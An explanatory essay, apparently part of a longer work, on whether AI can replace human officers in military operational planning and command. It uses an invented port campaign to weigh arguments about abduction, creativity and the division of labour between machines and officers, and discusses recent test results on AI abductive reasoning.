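# Can AI Take Over Operational Planning and Command from Human Officers?

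## What operational planning and command consist of, and what is in dispute

Operational planning is the design of a military campaign. Planners decide which battles and other actions a force will undertake, in what order, with what resources and at what risk, so that the actions together serve a political aim. Command is the lawful authority to order forces to carry out such a plan, and responsibility for the result. The commander sets the direction and makes the decisions, while a staff of officers gathers information, develops options and writes orders.

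Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, from searching documents to drafting orders and suggesting plans. Officers and scholars disagree about how much of the work AI can take over. Many think that planning a campaign and commanding a force require creativity that AI will not have in the foreseeable future, and that AI should therefore support decisions but not make them. Others expect AI to plan, and eventually to command, better than people do. Much of the disagreement depends on how a headquarters works, especially which parts of the work require creativity.

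### The levels of war

Military writers commonly divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders choose the aims of a war and the means they will commit to it. At the tactical level, units fight. At the operational level, between these two, commanders arrange battles and other actions into a campaign that serves the strategic aim.

The operational level entered American thinking only in 1982, when the US Army introduced it in a new edition of its main manual, according to *Levels of Failure* (LeFever, 2020). LeFever, a Marine Corps officer, argues that the three-level model explains the link between policy and tactics poorly, partly because strategy has spread well beyond military affairs. The US Army's *Operations* (2022) has four levels because it splits strategy into national and theater levels (a theater is a large region under one senior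 commander). *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* (Maxwell, 2025) announces a newer edition of that manual. Three levels are enough for the question of AI, though the boundaries are loose and some commanders work at more than one level.

The levels differ roughly by scale. Brigades, which have a few thousand soldiers each, and smaller units fight engagements lasting minutes or hours. Divisions and corps fight battles lasting days or months. Above them, theater commands and joint task forces (headquarters that combine land, sea and air forces for one mission) set the objectives for those battles and supply the resources. The U.S. Army expects commanders at this level to look past the immediate situation and create favorable conditions for the subordinates who will do the fighting.

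### An invented campaign: the port of Maren

Suppose an enemy state has occupied a coastal province of an allied country. The government orders a joint task force to restore the ally's control before winter, without striking the enemy's own territory. Retaking the province requires three divisions, but the task force can supply only one over open beaches. It therefore needs Maren, the province's only deep-water port.

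One enemy brigade holds the port city of Maren. Two enemy divisions inland will arrive to reinforce it on day ten, and they must cross a river by one of two bridges. The task force has a division at sea that could land on day four and would need five to eight days to take the city, so Maren would fall between day nine and day twelve, possibly after the reinforcements arrive. Aircraft could destroy the bridges and delay the reinforcements by about a week, but the task force will want the same bridges for its own advance inland. An airborne brigade could seize the bridges intact, but it would have to hold out until help came.

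The operational problem is what to do about Maren, the bridges and the two inland divisions, and in what order, as distinct from the tactical question of how a battalion clears the docks and the strategic question of whether to fight for the province at all. Each operational choice changes the value of the others. Hochfellner (2026) makes the general point in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that reinforcing one line of effort may bring a local success while another runs out of strength, and that waiting preserves forces but gives up tempo and initiative.

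The US 9th Infantry Division faced much the same problem in a real campaign in June 1944, when it had to prepare each operation while still fighting the one before. It drove west across the Cotentin Peninsula in Normandy and reached the far coast on June 18, cutting off the German forces to the north. The next day it turned toward the port of Cherbourg, which its corps took on June 27. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on how divisions plan in large-scale combat operations, credits effective planning as well as combat experience for the division's success.

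### From mission to order

The US Army turns a mission into an order through the seven-step military decision-making process (MDMP). Joint headquarters use a similar process. D'Alessio, Aitella and colleagues (2024), in *What about Military Decision-Making?*, trace the MDMP's origins to the Prussian General Staff of the late nineteenth century. A staff using the MDMP would work through the Maren problem roughly as follows.

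Receipt of mission begins when the order to secure Maren arrives from the higher headquarters. The staff collects maps, intelligence and its running estimates (each section's current picture of its field, such as fuel or air defense) and works out how much time is available. The commander gives initial guidance. The staff then sends subordinate units a warning order so they can start preparing.

In mission analysis, the staff works out what the task requires from the order, the intelligence and the commander's guidance. It lists the tasks the order states and those it only implies, such as clearing mines from the harbor. It also lists the limits on action, here the ban on strikes across the border, and the assumptions behind any plan. The staff then drafts a statement of the problem and a mission statement, which the commander approves. The commander also issues guidance for the rest of the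 planning and an intent, which is a short account of the operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about. The staff proposes criteria that will be used later to judge plans.

Course of action development turns the mission, intent and guidance into candidate plans, or courses of action (COAs), each with a sketch and a statement of which unit does what. The staff does most of this work, though many commanders take part directly. For Maren, the staff might produce three: assault from the sea at once; cut the bridges to isolate the garrison, then attack it; or feint toward a smaller harbor up the coast to draw the inland divisions the wrong way, then land at Maren. The candidates must differ in substance. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the best plan is among them, since the later steps can only test and compare plans someone has already thought of.

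In course of action analysis, the staff war-games each candidate plan against the enemy's likely responses, using its estimates and the intelligence picture, and records where the plan fails. The war game produces refined plans, a list of decisions the commander will face during the operation, and prepared alternatives. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, which outlines the Marines' similar method, lists "branches" (variations in case events take another turn) and "sequels" (operations that follow from the outcome) among the results.

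In course of action comparison, the staff scores the war-gamed plans against the criteria and recommends one. The ranking depends on how much weight each criterion gets. The immediate assault may rank first if speed counts double, but doubling the weight of an undamaged harbor may favor isolating the garrison instead. Somebody has to decide which criteria matter more, and the commander can change the weights.

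In course of action approval, the commander receives the scored plans and the recommendation, and may accept a plan, change it, or reject them all and send the staff back to work. The commander also decides which risks the force will take. In orders production, the last step, the staff turns the approved plan into a written order with tasks, timings and annexes. The commander approves the order, and the staff makes sure that subordinate units understand it.

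Approving the plan is the commander's most visible act, but the commander shapes it well before then. Under Army doctrine, as three officers summarize it for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, the commander drives planning and the staff supports it. The commander frames the problem, defines the end state, chooses the general approach and accepts risk. The staff runs estimates, synchronizes units, compares options and writes the planning documents. A machine that framed the problem would therefore take over part of the commander's work, even if a general still signed the order.

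Planning continues after the order goes out. A division headquarters, which works at the tactical level, typically has one cell controlling the current fight, a second preparing the next one and a third planning further ahead. At Maren, the equivalent cells would run the landing, prepare to open the harbor and plan the advance inland at the same time. The U.S. Army allots only five people to the cell that prepares a division's next fight and nine to its long-range plans cell, in a headquarters that can have more than 580 people.

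Army trainers who watch these staffs in exercises report that the staffs often send a plan from development straight to targeting without a war game, or squeeze the two steps into one meeting. A fair comparison would therefore judge machine planning against what tired staffs produce under time pressure, which may fall well short of what the manual prescribes.

### Command as art, control as science

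US joint doctrine, which applies to all the country's armed services, defines command as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Command includes responsibility for using resources well, planning and directing the employment of forces, and for the health, welfare, morale and discipline of the people in them. The wider term "command and control" covers the exercise of that authority and, in practice, the staff, procedures and systems a commander uses to exercise it.

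The U.S. Army has long divided the subject into an art and a science. Its *Mission Command* (2012) defines the art of command as the "creative and skillful" use of authority through timely decisions and leadership. Examples include delegating authority, allocating resources and judging how tightly to control subordinates. The science of control consists of the systems and procedures that improve a commander's understanding and help a force accomplish its mission. It deals with things a staff can measure, such as movement rates, fuel consumption and the effects of weapons.

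At Maren, the science of control covers how many trucks can cross a bridge in an hour and how long the mines will take to clear. The art of command covers whether to destroy the bridges when the task force will need them in three weeks. The division is useful, but the categories overlap. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), which replaced the 2012 manual, no longer formally defines "art of command" and "science of control," though it still describes command as more art than science and control as more science than art. It adds that control also involves some art, because a commander must judge what subordinates can do and how much will go wrong.

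Operational planning doctrine also mentions creativity explicitly. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of the joint planning manual, defines operational art as the cognitive approach by which commanders and staffs, supported by their "skill, knowledge, experience, creativity, and judgment," develop strategies, campaigns and operations by integrating ends, ways and means while evaluating risk. Hochfellner likewise describes a mixture of systematic methods of analysis and elements that come from experience, creativity and judgment. The idea is much older than these manuals, and its best-known source is the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's account of military genius.

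People who want to keep machines in a supporting role can fairly cite this doctrine as evidence that the American armed forces regard creativity as part of the job, but it does not show that only humans can supply it. The 2012 glossary defines the art of command but not creativity, so it is unclear what a machine would have to do to qualify. The 2019 manual goes further and says that command "depends on actions only human beings can perform," but it says this while describing command and does not test the claim against any machine. Officers wrote both texts to teach other officers, before generative AI (systems that produce text and other content on request) reached their headquarters.

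The manuals also give a separate reason for keeping people in command. The U.S. Army holds that command is personal, so only an individual can command, not an organization or a headquarters. Commanders may delegate authority to subordinates but remain responsible for what those subordinates do. This rule would apply even if a machine were more inventive than any general, so it has to be argued separately.

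### From support to delegation

"Using AI in planning" can mean anything from using a search engine to having AI command in place of a general. The table lists six degrees of AI involvement, with an example of each from Maren.

| What the machine does | Example at Maren | What people do | Type of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves information | Finds every report on the two bridges and their load limits | Read the reports and draw conclusions | Decision support |
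| Drafts | Turns the planners' spoken concept into a formatted order | Correct and approve the text | Decision support |
| Proposes options | Offers three ways of taking the port | Choose, change, add or reject options | Decision support |
| Ranks options | Scores the three and recommends cutting the bridges first | Choose, with the ranking in front of them | Decision support |
| Decides subject to veto | Will send the strike order in thirty minutes unless someone cancels it | Step in, if they see a reason to in time | Delegated decision |
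| Decides alone | Sends the strike order and informs the headquarters afterward | Set limits in advance and review results | Delegated decision |

A machine supports officers when it informs them, proposes plans or ranks the options. A decision is delegated to the machine when its choice takes effect unless a person intervenes. The difference shows if everyone in the headquarters does nothing. A plan on a ranked list waits for somebody to choose it, but under a veto arrangement the aircraft take off.

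The officers writing for the Modern War Institute describe a brigade staff that has already used AI in an exercise to extract tasks from a higher order, draft its own orders and generate hard questions for planning meetings. All of these uses are forms of support.

The scale applies to single decisions, so one headquarters can sit at several points on it. It might let a machine decide alone when to fire at incoming missiles, because there are only seconds to respond, but only let it draft the campaign plan. "Agentic" staff work is harder to place. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) defines it as letting machines make staff decisions autonomously in pursuit of an objective. If such a system prepared the Maren plan overnight, it might drop an assumption about the weather, discard the feint as too risky and war-game the remaining two options. The commander would then pick one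 in the morning. That final choice would count as decision support, but several of the decisions that shaped the options would have been delegated to the machine, and the commander might never learn of them.

The test also describes only the formal arrangement. A commander who approves every recommendation without examining it still has the right to choose but is no longer using it. Finding out how often that happens requires evidence from real use.

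### The claim in dispute

The claim that AI cannot supply the creativity that command requires can mean that it never will, because of what a machine is, or only that it cannot in the foreseeable future. Writers do not always distinguish between the two.

Wilcox and Metcalf make both an argument from principle and a forecast. They argue that command decisions require abduction, meaning inference that proposes a hypothesis to explain something surprising, and that generative AI models lack this ability "by the nature of their very design" because they depend on patterns in existing data. Their forecast is that the case for handing staff work to autonomous agents may be invalid "in the near term," though they accept that the technology will evolve. The argument from principle applies only to systems that learn from existing text and data. If it succeeds, it rules out creative command by those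 systems but leaves open what systems of another design might do.

The two forms of the claim need different evidence and support different policies. Anyone who argues that machines can never be creative in the relevant sense must identify something that no machine could have, and a poor performance by this year's model is weak evidence for that. A forecast depends heavily on current performance and can go out of date quickly. Wilcox and Metcalf drew on July 2025 wargames with a system built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. An army could write a permanent rule against machine command if the strong claim is right, while the weaker claim justifies a rule that the army reviews as the systems change.

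Neither form is enough to show that AI must stay in a supporting role. One must also show that the decisions in question need creativity, and many decisions in a campaign may not, probably including the choice of which trucks cross the bridge first. A creative machine would not be enough to show that AI should go beyond a supporting role, either. Hochfellner asks whether AI that could integrate knowledge, experience and creativity would replace traditional ideas of operational art, and still concludes that military education should preserve the primacy of human decision-making.

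Writers take three broad positions. Some hold that machines lack the insight needed to decide what to do about a place like Maren, so they may inform the decision but must not make it. Others would have machines calculate, draft and check while officers continue to frame the problem, accept risk and make the final choice. A third group expects machines to plan so much faster and better than any staff that they will come to direct campaigns themselves. Wilcox and Metcalf report and dispute a prediction that this would reduce human commanders to "agents" of the AI.

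## The argument that command needs a creativity machines lack

Officers and scholars who want to keep machines out of command often start from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon and wrote *On War*, published posthumously in 1832. Clausewitz opposed theorists of his time who hoped to reduce generalship to rules. Heinrich von Bülow, for example, tried to derive correct operations from the geometry of an army's supply lines. Clausewitz objected that such rules leave out danger, chance and, above all, an enemy who reacts.

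Clausewitz used the word "genius" for the combination of intellect and temperament that suits a person to war. A genius works outside the rules. Theory can explain afterward why a brilliant decision was right, but nobody could have derived the decision from a list of principles beforehand. Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863 is a good example. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), an article on military advice from AI that officers cannot explain, opens with it. Against the advice of William Sherman, his most trusted subordinate, Grant crossed the Mississippi below the fortress, marched inland with a thin supply line, and captured the city that July.

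One component of genius is coup d'oeil, French for "glance," which originally meant an officer's eye for ground and distance. Breaking Defense (2021) describes a general like Napoleon standing on a hill, reading the whole battlefield and sending off a rider with new orders. It adds that by Gettysburg, battles had grown too big for one commander to see. Clausewitz had already extended the term to the mind's eye, the ability to quickly recognize a truth that others would miss or reach only after long study. At Maren, a commander with coup d'oeil might see at once that the bridges matter more than the port, well before the staff could demonstrate it.

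This describes what good commanders do, but Clausewitz did not explain how they do it. He also agreed with Napoleon that many of a supreme commander's decisions resemble mathematical problems worthy of Newton or Euler. Machines now do research mathematics, so that comparison gives less reason to think command requires a human. An argument against machine command based on Clausewitz has to identify the mental ability behind the insight and show that machines lack it.

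### Deduction, induction and abduction

People who argue that command needs a creativity machines lack usually mean abduction, one of three kinds of inference that logicians commonly distinguish. Suppose on day three at Maren the task force stops picking up radio signals from one of the two enemy divisions inland.

*Deduction* applies a rule to a case. The division can cross the river only by the two bridges, aircraft have watched both without a break, and nothing has crossed. The division is therefore still on the far side. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

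*Induction* generalizes from past cases. Earlier in the war, enemy divisions went silent twelve times, and ten of those times they attacked within two days. The staff concludes that this one will probably attack too. More cases improve the estimate, as long as the enemy keeps behaving as before.

*Abduction* is reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. On day four a drone films the silent division's fuel trucks driving away from Maren, which does not look like preparation for an attack. A planner suggests that the enemy has given up the port and means to defend the hills behind the river. That would explain both the silence and the trucks. But the division might instead have run short of fuel, or it might want the task force to believe it is leaving, so the staff needs to check the planner's hypothesis before relying on it.

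The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term "abduction". Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give its form: A would imply B; B is the case; so A is plausible. As a deduction this would be a fallacy, since many other things could also imply B. They also distinguish weak abduction, which produces a plausible hypothesis without committing to it, from strong abduction, which picks the best of several. A staff needs both, because it has to think of the possibility that the enemy is withdrawing before it can weigh that against other explanations.

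### Hunter and Bowen's argument

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, use the difference between induction and abduction to argue that AI is unfit for command. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The nature of war demands decisions that depend on abduction.
2. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI, relies on induction.
3. The two kinds of inference are not interchangeable, so skill at one does not become skill at the other.
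4. More data or more computing power will therefore not remove AI's limits in command.

The conclusion goes further than the common view that AI may support decisions but not make them. Hunter and Bowen call it "dangerously wrong" to predict that AI will make command decisions or even assist with them, and they include tactical as well as strategic command. Anyone who accepts all four steps of the argument therefore has a reason to distrust a machine's list of options as well as its decisions.

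The argument starts from the variety of war. Wilcox and Metcalf, who make a similar argument, cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War to the present and found no meaningful pattern in them. They also quote the Duke of Wellington, who described the business of war as finding out what you don't know from what you do, or "guessing what was at the other side of the hill." Wilcox and Metcalf call this deduction, but abduction describes it better.

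The second and third steps owe much to *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by the computer scientist Erik Larson, which Hunter and Bowen credit with giving them the "initial spark" for their article. Larson argues that AI research has produced machines that deduce and machines that generalize from data, but none that can perform abduction in the open-ended way people do every day. The deductive machines, called "expert systems," came first and applied rules that programmers had taken from human specialists. They scaled poorly and could not handle the uncertainty of war, according to the Modern War Institute's *AI's Not to Reason Why Because We Don't Know If It Can*. Machine learning replaced the handwritten rules with patterns drawn from data. Larson thinks neither approach, nor a combination of the two, leads to abduction, because abduction requires picking a relevant hypothesis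 from an unlimited number, and nobody knows how to program that.

A point David Hume made in the eighteenth century also supports this argument: no number of past observations proves that the next one will match them. A commander who has seen an enemy do the same thing ten times can still be surprised the eleventh time, and a clever enemy will create the pattern deliberately to set up the surprise.

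The meaning of "abduction" varies across this literature. In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* (May 2025), William Barry and Wilcox define abductive logic as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable." This describes a hard situation rather than a kind of inference, since a commander can respond to the unknowable by deduction, by habit or by tossing a coin. The article also quotes Hunter and Bowen as writing that command needs several kinds of inference plus the judgment to know when to use each, and that this judgment is "something AI technologies cannot do." Their claim concerns judgment rather than abduction, so a machine that proposed excellent hypotheses would not refute it.

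### Why success at Go may prove little about war

Hunter and Bowen reject the comparison between war and the games that AI has mastered. Optimists about military AI often point out that programs have beaten the best human players at steadily harder games, with IBM's Deep Blue winning at chess in 1997 and DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go in 2016. War might then seem to be the next step up in difficulty. Two earlier writers had argued that AlphaGo's achievement was neither warfare nor strategy, but Hunter and Bowen find even them "not pessimistic enough" because they did not examine the logic by which such programs decide.

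Go has fixed rules, a board both players can see in full, and a score that decides who won. A program can therefore play itself millions of times and learn from every result. In war the enemy hides, the two sides may disagree about what counts as winning, and nobody can replay the campaign. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, adds that an adversary rarely plays by the same rules and often tries to change them or invent new ones.

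The biggest obstacle Hunter and Bowen see is undecidability, the mathematical result that for some problems no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite 2019 work by Alex Churchill and colleagues showing that players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can arrange the cards so that the game carries out any computation a computer could perform. No program can therefore always work out who will win, and if a card game cannot be fully calculated, surely war cannot be either.

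But if the standard is finding the winning move every time, the result limits people as much as programs. A general only needs to do better than the opponent. People play *Magic* well without solving it, and a program might too. The contrast between games and war does show that a victory at Go is poor evidence of military skill, but it doesn't show how a machine would perform outside games. Evidence of that has to come from other kinds of task.

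### Johnson and Boyd's "orientation"

Johnson reaches a similar conclusion from the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd described decision-making as a loop in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts (the "OODA loop"). Many officers take his lesson to be that whoever completes the loop faster gets ahead of the enemy, which makes AI look ideal for the task.

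Johnson thinks this reading misses the second step. For Boyd, orientation consists of the "images, views, or impressions of the world" that a person acquires from heredity, culture, experience and unfolding events. It affects what people notice, which choices occur to them and how they act. The results of their actions then change their orientation. The staff at Maren sees fuel trucks on a drone feed, but to understand what the trucks mean, a person needs some idea of what this enemy fears and what losses its government can tolerate.

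Johnson argues that a machine-learning system learns from a fixed set of data and lacks the contact that people have with the political and cultural setting. In new situations, people can use abduction and "metacognition," the ability to examine their own thinking. Johnson lists questions that patterns in the data cannot settle, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should sue for peace instead of escalating.

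Johnson's clearest case is nuclear crisis. There is almost no real data on how two nuclear-armed states behave on the brink of war, so designers would have to train a machine on simulations. That is true, but no living commander has fought a nuclear war either. A commander would reason from history, theory and analogy, and a language model can learn much of that from written sources too. Scarce data handicaps both, so Johnson's conclusion follows only if people cope with it better.

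Boyd's theory does not require that conclusion. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, also builds on Boyd but argues for teams in which people and machines fit each other's ways of thinking, so that the whole team adapts under uncertainty. If orientation can belong to a team, a machine's lack of full orientation is a reason to design the team carefully, but not necessarily to exclude the machine.

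### The exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan

Wilcox and Metcalf describe an observed case of a model failing to abduce. On July 1, 2025, Army officers taking the basic course for strategists had to propose US policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. They could use Donovan, a Scale AI system. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Afterward, the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had failed to address Taiwan ever since it dropped out of the news.

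Taiwan was not in the scenario or the students' papers, and it never appeared in the model's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could only return language predicted from earlier data, and that abduction "was required and not present." They add that no amount of prompting will produce unforeseen insights from a model with this limit.

The students also missed Taiwan. If the omission shows that the model cannot abduce, it shows the same about a class of Army strategists. The facilitator, the only person who noticed the gap, had watched several classes make the same mistake and was therefore generalizing from past cases, which is induction.

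Bringing up Taiwan also probably does not require abduction. Taiwan is among the most discussed subjects in writing about conflict between the United States and China, so a system that works purely by association would be likely to mention it. The model may have left Taiwan out because the prompt was narrow, or because it tends to stay within the scenario it receives. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report that anyone asked the model which regional interests the proposal left out, which would have been a simple check.

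Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence "anecdotal and experiential." The exercise is a useful warning that a model may share its users' blind spots instead of correcting them, but it is weak evidence of an inability built into machine learning.

### Does training by induction limit a system to induction?

Hunter and Bowen's second step is correct about how machines learn. Developers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind most generative AI, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This procedure generalizes from examples, but we can't infer from that how the finished system will handle a new problem. For example, a network trained on thousands of sums may have memorized them or found a way of adding, and we can find out which only by testing it on new sums.

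The third step also needs qualification, because it is much weaker for choosing among explanations than for inventing them. Probability theory offers a way of choosing. By Bayes' theorem,

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

In words, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e is proportional to the probability of h beforehand multiplied by the probability of e if h is true. Suppose the staff at Maren starts with a 70% chance that the silent division will relieve the port, 20% that it will withdraw to the hills and 10% that it is out of fuel. The staff puts the chance of seeing fuel trucks drive away at 5% if the division will relieve the port, 60% if it will withdraw and 30% if it is out of fuel. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.035, 0.12 and 0.03. Dividing each product by their sum gives 19%, 65% and 16%, so withdrawal is now the most likely explanation.

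Past cases can supply estimates for all of these numbers, so induction can handle much of strong abduction. Floridi and colleagues report that some philosophers regard inference to the best explanation as a qualitative form of this calculation, while others, notably Igor Douven, disagree. But the formula can only rank hypotheses that someone has listed. If the staff never thinks of a ruse, the possibility gets no probability. The argument against machines is strongest for the creative part of abduction, which is getting the right hypothesis onto the list.

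Test results follow the same division. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 short puzzles to eight openly available models and 120 people, each of whom answered 40. Each puzzle gives the beginning and end of a story and two explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair and the performers later have to make something "seem like part of the act." The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. The models chose the better explanation 82.5% to 89.4% of the time, and the people 78.8%. Models and people also tended to fail on the same puzzles. The puzzles may have been in some models' training data, though Arthur notes that memorization would have produced near-perfect scores.

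In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a wider range of tasks. On stories from the same collection that Arthur used, the models averaged 84.5% when they picked an explanation and 38.2% when they wrote one. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Guessing earns nothing on the writing task, and an automated judge compares each answer with a single reference explanation, so a sensible but different explanation could be marked wrong. Still, this result fits Hunter and Bowen's suspicion better than Arthur's result does.

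*AbductionBench* also included a task closer to the work of a headquarters, in which models had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks while evidence arrived in four to six installments. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model gave the same name every time. It started with a wrong answer and ended with the right one in only seven runs, and the best model identified the right group in 44% of its cases. An officer who treated the first report from Maren this way would endanger the landing force. However, Salimi and colleagues did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and for these runs they switched off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum. They also compared the models only with other machines, so the study does not show how often people would have changed their minds.

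Other research also finds that LLMs are weak at abduction. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that abductive reasoning in LLMs "remains at an early stage." These findings suggest an ability that is weak and varies from task to task, which fits poorly with the claim that machines lack it in principle.

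Floridi and colleagues reply to all such results by arguing that LLMs have a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance." People fill their writing with explanations, so a system that imitates the writing will produce text that looks like explanation, without any grasp of whether it is true. On this view, a correct answer about Alec's phone shows only that similar stories are common. The models generate candidate explanations but do not check them against reality unless someone connects them to other systems that can.

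The reply is serious for anyone asking whether machines reason, but it matters less to a commander. If a model suggests that the enemy is withdrawing to the hills, and a drone confirms it, the task force benefits whether or not the model inferred anything. Floridi and colleagues accept that LLMs can help people generate hypotheses, as long as people examine the output critically. The machine then contributes to the inventive half of abduction while officers do the checking, which is nearly the reverse of the division of labor that defenders of human creativity have in mind.

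The fourth step, that more data and computing power will not help, can be tested. Arthur ran one model at low and high effort, a setting that controls how much computation it does before answering. On the third of the puzzles that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 53.8% at low effort to 69.2% at high effort. Salimi and colleagues got mixed results when they asked models to reason step by step. This helped a great deal when the answer followed from a chain of premises, but it often hurt when the task was to form an open-ended hypothesis. On one such task, a small model fell from 40% to under 3%.

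The kind of data may matter more than the amount. *GEAR* (2025) describes an automatic way to score machine-made hypotheses by whether they fit the observations, make predictions about new cases and differ from one another. Developers can use the scores to train models to produce better hypotheses. The method works only where a program can check the hypothesis, so it can be used for number patterns but not for an enemy's intentions. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025), a review, reports that researchers have also trained models to offer uncommon explanations of everyday events, but that data sets devoted to abduction are still rare in science and design.

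Wilcox and Metcalf anticipate a related objection, that machines could learn by playing out many simulated wars. They answer that simulations depend on their data, so a machine that starts from bad data learns the wrong lessons. The exercises armies use to train officers have the same weakness, but officers also bring experience from outside the exercise.

### How reliably do commanders perform abduction?

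People who make this argument often compare machines with human creativity at its best. One example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an automated system warned of incoming American missiles. Johnson recounts that the system had mistaken light reflecting off clouds for a missile. Petrov judged the alarm false because, he later said, the system showed only five missiles, and nobody would start a nuclear war with five. No one had been in that position before, and his hypothesis, which accounted for the small number of missiles, may have prevented a catastrophe.

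Human judgment has also failed. In the fall of 1973, Israeli military intelligence watched Egypt mass troops along the Suez Canal and believed until hours before the attack that the buildup was an exercise. The analysts had plenty of evidence but fitted it to the explanation they already held, much as the models in *AbductionBench* did. Johnson also mentions a Patriot missile battery in 2003 whose automated system mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The operators did not correct the error, and an American pilot died. Two and a half weeks after the Taiwan exercise, a team at the Army War College stuck with a machine's flawed plan.

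Johnson, who defends human command, accepts that mental shortcuts often produce biases and blind spots, but argues that they also allow quick judgments under stress, and that experience, culture and emotion give people "a sporting chance" of judging clearly in the chaos of war. Hunter and Bowen can add that a good commander knows when to stop trusting a pattern, an ability that none of the tests described above measures directly.

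Both points are plausible, but Johnson supports his with theory and individual cases rather than trials in which commanders and machines faced the same problem. Famous cases are also a biased sample, since people remember Petrov and Grant because they were right, while many officers who trusted an equally strong intuition lost their battles. Nobody has a good estimate of how often coup d'oeil is right, so human superiority in this respect remains an assumption, although it may well be correct for war as a whole.

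### "Never" or "not yet"

Hunter and Bowen's title includes the word "never," and the podcast Angry Planet's *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions* introduced their article as skewering the idea that AI "will ever be able to make command decisions." Their argument supports a weaker claim, because it concerns only machine learning, which the article also calls "narrow" AI. Hunter and Bowen set aside "general" AI on the grounds that it exists only in science fiction and that, according to Larson, no known research program could lead to it. The lack of a research program is a reason to doubt that general AI will arrive soon, but it does not show that general AI is impossible. Larson argues against the belief that human-level AI is inevitable, and treats its possibility as an open scientific question.

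Other writers on the same side also leave room for change, and even the argument from design usually rules out only current methods. Johnson says that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence in every area, could in principle complete the whole OODA loop without people and outwit any human adversary. Floridi and colleagues limit their claims to mainstream models that work by completing text. Barry and Wilcox want the Army to invest in hybrid systems that combine generative AI with explicit rules, partly because they distrust purely generative ones.

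The training method has also changed since Hunter and Bowen wrote. Arthur explains that developers now train "reasoning" models partly by rewarding correct answers, not only by having them imitate text. One could still call this induction, since the model generalizes from what earned a reward, but a definition that includes trial and error also covers much of how officers acquire their judgment, which makes it harder to contrast machines with people.

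Defenders can reasonably reply that training with rewards requires a score, and that these models improve mostly on problems whose answers somebody can check. The staff at Maren cannot find out whether the withdrawal hypothesis is right soon enough for a model to train on the answer, and nobody may ever know whether another plan would have led to fewer deaths. A machine could therefore become very good at checkable problems and remain unreliable at campaign design. This argument is more defensible than the one from the three kinds of inference, but it is a prediction that experience with better systems could overturn.

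Hochfellner instead considers the case in which AI does acquire creativity. This condition would be hard to meet, because his account of operational art includes testing assumptions within a particular social and political setting, as well as skills that people acquire through learning and socialization. He nevertheless thinks that AI can already imitate some elements of operational planning, and he recommends that armies teach officers to use it in simulation-supported exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection.

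Hochfellner's preference for human decision-making does not depend on what machines cannot do, so the next advance in AI would not undermine it. But this also means that his hypothetical removes machines' lack of creativity as a reason for keeping a general in charge. An army that still wanted one would have to give another reason, such as the commander's legal responsibility for the force.

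## The argument for dividing the work between officers and machines

Most Western armed forces use AI in planning but do not let it command. Machines search, calculate and draft, while officers decide what matters and what to risk. An officer can favor this arrangement without taking a position on whether machines are capable of abduction. Its best-known defense comes from economics and depends on which part of a decision AI makes cheaper.

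### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into four parts. *Data* are the facts a headquarters collects, such as drone footage of the bridges at Maren. *Prediction* fills in missing information, such as whether the vehicles in the footage are tanks and whether they will reach the river by morning. *Judgment* is deciding how good or bad each possible result would be. *Action* is carrying out the choice.

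Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, hold that recent advances in AI, from image recognition to victory at Go, are all advances in prediction. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and therefore more butter. Similarly, when predictions become easier to make, a headquarters will use more of them, and it will need good data to produce them and people who can judge their worth. They conclude that AI makes data and judgment more valuable, and that relying on it more heavily will make people more important in war.

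Goldfarb and Lindsay see the same pattern in earlier technology. Guided weapons and digital sensors allowed smaller forces to do more, but directing those forces required larger headquarters and better-educated staffs. They expect AI to extend this burden even to junior soldiers, who will have to decide whether to trust a prediction and whether acting on it serves the mission.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, set out the underlying model. In its simplest form, a decision-maker picks the action x with the highest value of

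Σ P(θ | s) × u(x, θ)

Here θ is a possible state of the world, s is the machine's signal about it, and u is the payoff from taking action x in that state. The sum is over all possible states. Prediction supplies P, and judgment u. Agrawal and colleagues assume that somebody has to spend time and effort working out u, whereas textbook decision theory treats it as known.

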